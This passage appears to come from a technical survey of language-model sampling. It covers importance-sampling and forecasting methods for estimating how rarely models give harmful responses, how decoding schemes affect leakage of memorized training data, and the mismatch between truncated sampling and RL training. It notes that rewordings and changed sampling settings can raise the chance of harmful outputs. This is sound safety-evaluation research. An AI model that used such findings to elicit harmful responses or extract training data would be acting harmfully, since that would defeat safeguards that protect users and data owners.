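| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The two columns differ in both the decoding method and the number of attempts, so temperature alone does not explain the gap. The right-hand column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" response for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo show that the judge usually made fewer such mistakes, but some requests may be counted in this column because of a single misjudged response. According to work by Huang and colleagues, cited by Angell and colleagues, changing the sampling settings can also weaken the safeguards of some open models.

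### Estimating what a test is too small to find

Drawing 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute and still misses anything much rarer than one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model internally so that harmful responses become more common, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful response has probability 0.0001 in the original and 0.1 in the altered version, each appearance counts as 0.001. Its average contribution per sample is then 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, which matches its probability under the original model.

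This method matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works only if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can, so truncating the altered model's distribution could make the estimate too low. Angell and colleagues used the method to study 25 ordinary rewordings of each request and found that the estimated probability of harm could change by several orders of magnitude between rewordings. For one request to Phi-4, it ranged from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The first number is surely imprecise, but the difference is so large that the estimate for one phrasing is little help in predicting the estimate for another.

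Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a different source of rarity, the random choice of input. They decode greedily, so the output has no other randomness, and estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's first choice. They used three tiny models with one to four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens that end in a colon. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to give useful estimates.

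One of their importance-sampling methods draws inputs x from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(z_t(x) / T)

where p(x) is the original probability of the input, z_t(x) is the logit of the target token and T here controls the strength of the search. This is the formula for the aligned model again, with a logit in place of the reward. Metropolis–Hastings supplies the samples, and weights of p(x)/q(x) correct for the bias in the search.

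Their main alternative records the model's final internal vector for each of many random inputs, without searching for an input that triggers the target. It splits every vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines each first part with each second part. With 65,536 inputs, this would give 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

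Importance sampling was more accurate on average, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in the alternative because importance sampling relies on a search that can fail completely when triggering inputs are hard to find. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where the probability of a chosen output is easy to state even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

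In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found such failures in practice. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, which nobody would have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu's method estimates a rare event's probability in stages. For example, if 1% of internal states pass a first threshold, 1% of those pass a second, and 1% of those trigger the target, the target's probability is one in a million, but no stage involves an event rarer than 1%.

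The best method depended on how much worse underestimates were than overestimates. When the two were about equally bad, the staged method did better than recombining vectors on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were much worse, recombining vectors could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be a reason to prefer it for a safety audit. These results are all for single tokens from very small models, so they may not apply to longer outputs such as a harmful paragraph.

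### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for chance both in which queries a model receives and in which responses it samples. Every query has some probability of eliciting a bad response, and for a few queries that probability is much higher than for the rest. Jones and colleagues estimate the highest probability among the queries when a model receives far more of them than the test contained.

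The forecasting method converts each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme-value theory suggests that these scores should fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank, and extending the line gives the forecast. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so moving from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% multiplies −ln p by two thirds. If each further tenfold step does the same, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a −ln p of about 6.1, or a probability of 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 should have a probability of 1 in 60.

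In tests on requests for dangerous information, 86% of forecasts for the worst of 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the truth when based on 900 queries. Across test sizes from 100 to 1,000, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can compute directly, so they did not count other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku included them by sampling repeatedly. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, which will not hold if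 people adapt their requests to what works.

### What truncation removes

Truncation prevents only some rare responses. If a response is rare because it contains one very improbable token, almost any truncation rule makes it impossible. But a response can also be rare because it takes many ordinary choices in sequence. For example, twenty tokens with probability 0.5 each have a joint probability of about one in a million. A truncation rule that keeps all twenty makes the response more likely, because rescaling raises their probabilities.

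If an unusual prompt makes a harmful token the most probable one, every truncation rule that keeps the most probable tokens will keep it. A system that uses truncation can therefore be safer or less safe than it appears in a test with plain sampling.

*Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) measures how leakage of training data varies with the sampling scheme. Tiwari and Suh prompted two older open models, Llama and OPT, with 50-token passages from their training data and calculated the probability that each scheme would reproduce the continuation word for word. The continuations were four-token names and 50-token passages. They counted a text as leaked within X attempts if its probability exceeded 1/X.

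Greedy decoding leaked the most on a single attempt, but repeating it leaks nothing more, while further attempts with random schemes do leak more. Suppose a memorized name has four tokens. The correct first token has probability 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.6, and each of the other three correct tokens has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding never produces the name, while plain sampling produces it 29% of the time. In the experiments, random schemes overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 attempts, and within about 20 in all but one case. The usual measure allows only one attempt per text, so it understated leakage from random schemes by a factor of up to 2.14 for someone with 30 attempts.

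Truncation was much more effective against near misses. Under plain sampling, at least 36% of the names in one dataset and 52% in the other were more likely to appear with one wrong token than exactly right. With top-p at 0.6, the shares fell to 10% and 13%. This is expected because truncation removes most of the wrong tokens and raises the probability of any memorized text whose tokens all remain.

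### Wrong ratios in reinforcement learning

A mismatch can also arise during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training program raises the probabilities of tokens in the better ones and lowers them in the worse ones. The size and direction of the change depend on the advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average. Because the responses often come from a slightly older copy of the model, algorithms such as GRPO also use the ratio

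r(v) = p_current(v) / p_old(v)

where p_old(v) should be the probability with which the sampler actually drew the token. Problems start when the sampler truncates and the training program does not. The table applies top-p with p = 0.85 to the five-token example, with no change in the model between sampling and training.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full probability, used in training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
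| Probability when sampling | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | undefined | undefined |
| Average push on the logit | +0.056 | +0.028 | +0.017 | −0.070 | −0.030 |

Every ratio is 0.90, the retained mass, although it should be 1 because the model is the same. Over ten such steps, the ratios multiply to 0.35. Some software reports probabilities from before truncation. The ratio is then 1, which hides the fact that the tokens came from the truncated distribution.

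The last row shows the average push on each token's logit when every sampled token has an advantage of 1. An update raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all logits in proportion to their full probabilities, so the average push on a token is its sampling probability minus its full probability. With plain sampling these pushes are zero, as they should be if every token is equally good. With truncation, the logits of D and E fall only because the sampler could not draw them. If the advantage is −1, the signs reverse, and training raises the logits of the two tokens that truncation was supposed to suppress.

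If each token counts equally, these pushes don't cancel, even though advantages within a group average zero, because longer responses count for more. For example, if a correct response has 100 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a failed one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the average advantage per token is −0.25. Failed responses tend to be longer, so the net push can flatten the distribution step after step.

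Multiplying each update by its ratio only shrinks the pushes to 90% of their size. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) proves that no reweighting of the sampled tokens can remove them. In the paper's training runs with correct ratios, 98% of the effect on entropy remained.

### Reusing the truncation mask

*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the mismatch by recording which tokens the sampler kept at each step and applying the same mask during training. In the example, the training program sets the probabilities of D and E to zero and rescales the rest, as the sampler did, so the ratios become 1 and the average pushes become zero. DeepSeek prefers this to plain sampling because truncation keeps extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. It reports that top-p with the mask preserved the consistency of the model's language, but gives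 no figures for the mask alone.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used an earlier form of this idea, training a model over the top-p tokens of a periodically updated copy. *Stale but Stable* (2026) takes a simpler approach and generates its training responses at T = 1 with no truncation. A temperature mismatch is easier to fix than a truncation mismatch because the training program can divide its logits by the T used for sampling.

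Unlike DeepSeek, Wang and colleagues report figures. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, sampling with top-k at 20 followed by top-p at 0.95, and counted unfinished responses as failures. Without a correction, entropy rose sharply, and accuracy on new problems fell from 45.8% at the start to 28.1% after 25 steps and zero after 50. With rescaling over the sampled tokens, accuracy was 69.2% after 100 steps.

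A 9-billion-parameter model that began at 78.7% reached these accuracies after ten further steps:

| Sampling and training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, full probabilities in training | 75.3 |
| Truncated sampling, same tokens in training | 84.2 |
| Plain sampling | 84.0 |

The correction's benefit of almost 9 points has a wide interval, from 2.6 to 15.1. The starting model had also already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch, so some of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage. The larger collapse in the small model is harder to attribute to other causes. Wang and colleagues surveyed training reports and recipes and found that 7 of the 55 that disclosed their sampler used a mismatched one without correction.

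### A sampler that can stop truncating

*Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (Dia, 2026) varies the truncation during training. The method extends top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest. It sets n to γ times the entropy of the next-token distribution, within fixed limits, so truncation is stricter when the distribution is more concentrated. With γ = 5, an entropy of 0.1 nats gives n = 0.5, and an entropy of 1.27 nats, as in the five-token example, gives n = 6.4.

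For each response, a controller chooses one of ten values of γ from 5 to 32, or no truncation. It keeps a running estimate of how good each option is, draws a random value from a distribution reflecting the uncertainty in each estimate, and picks the option with the highest draw. It therefore picks promising options often but still tries the others.

Dia trained a reasoning model with 33 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active per token, and compared it with the same model trained without truncation. The table shows the difference at three response-length limits, averaged over the checkpoints saved during training. Codeforces, a set of programming contests, uses a rating scale like the one in chess.

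| Test | 8K tokens | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +4.2 | +2.2 | +3.1 |
| AIME 2025 | +3.7 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.0 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| IFBench, strict | +1.9 | +7.6 | +10.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | −59 | +230 | +212 |

The gains are largest on IFBench, which tests whether long responses follow precise instructions, and they grow with the length limit, which fits the idea that bad tokens do more harm in longer texts. On Codeforces at 8K tokens, the model trained with truncation wrote about 40% more solution tokens, so the loss there does not come from programs being cut short. The 7-point lead on AIME 2025 is about two of its 30 problems, and all the results come from one model.

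According to Dia, the option not to truncate is essential. Without it, training began well, but entropy and other warning signs later rose too high. An uncorrected mismatch between sampling and training can also raise entropy, so the option may have helped partly by making this mismatch less frequent.

It is less clear that the controller learned when truncation was useful. It scores each option by the entropy of the resulting distribution, not by whether the answers were right. Cutting off the least probable tokens cannot raise entropy, so at any step truncation never scores higher than leaving the distribution whole. Dia notes that the controller could use correctness as its signal instead.
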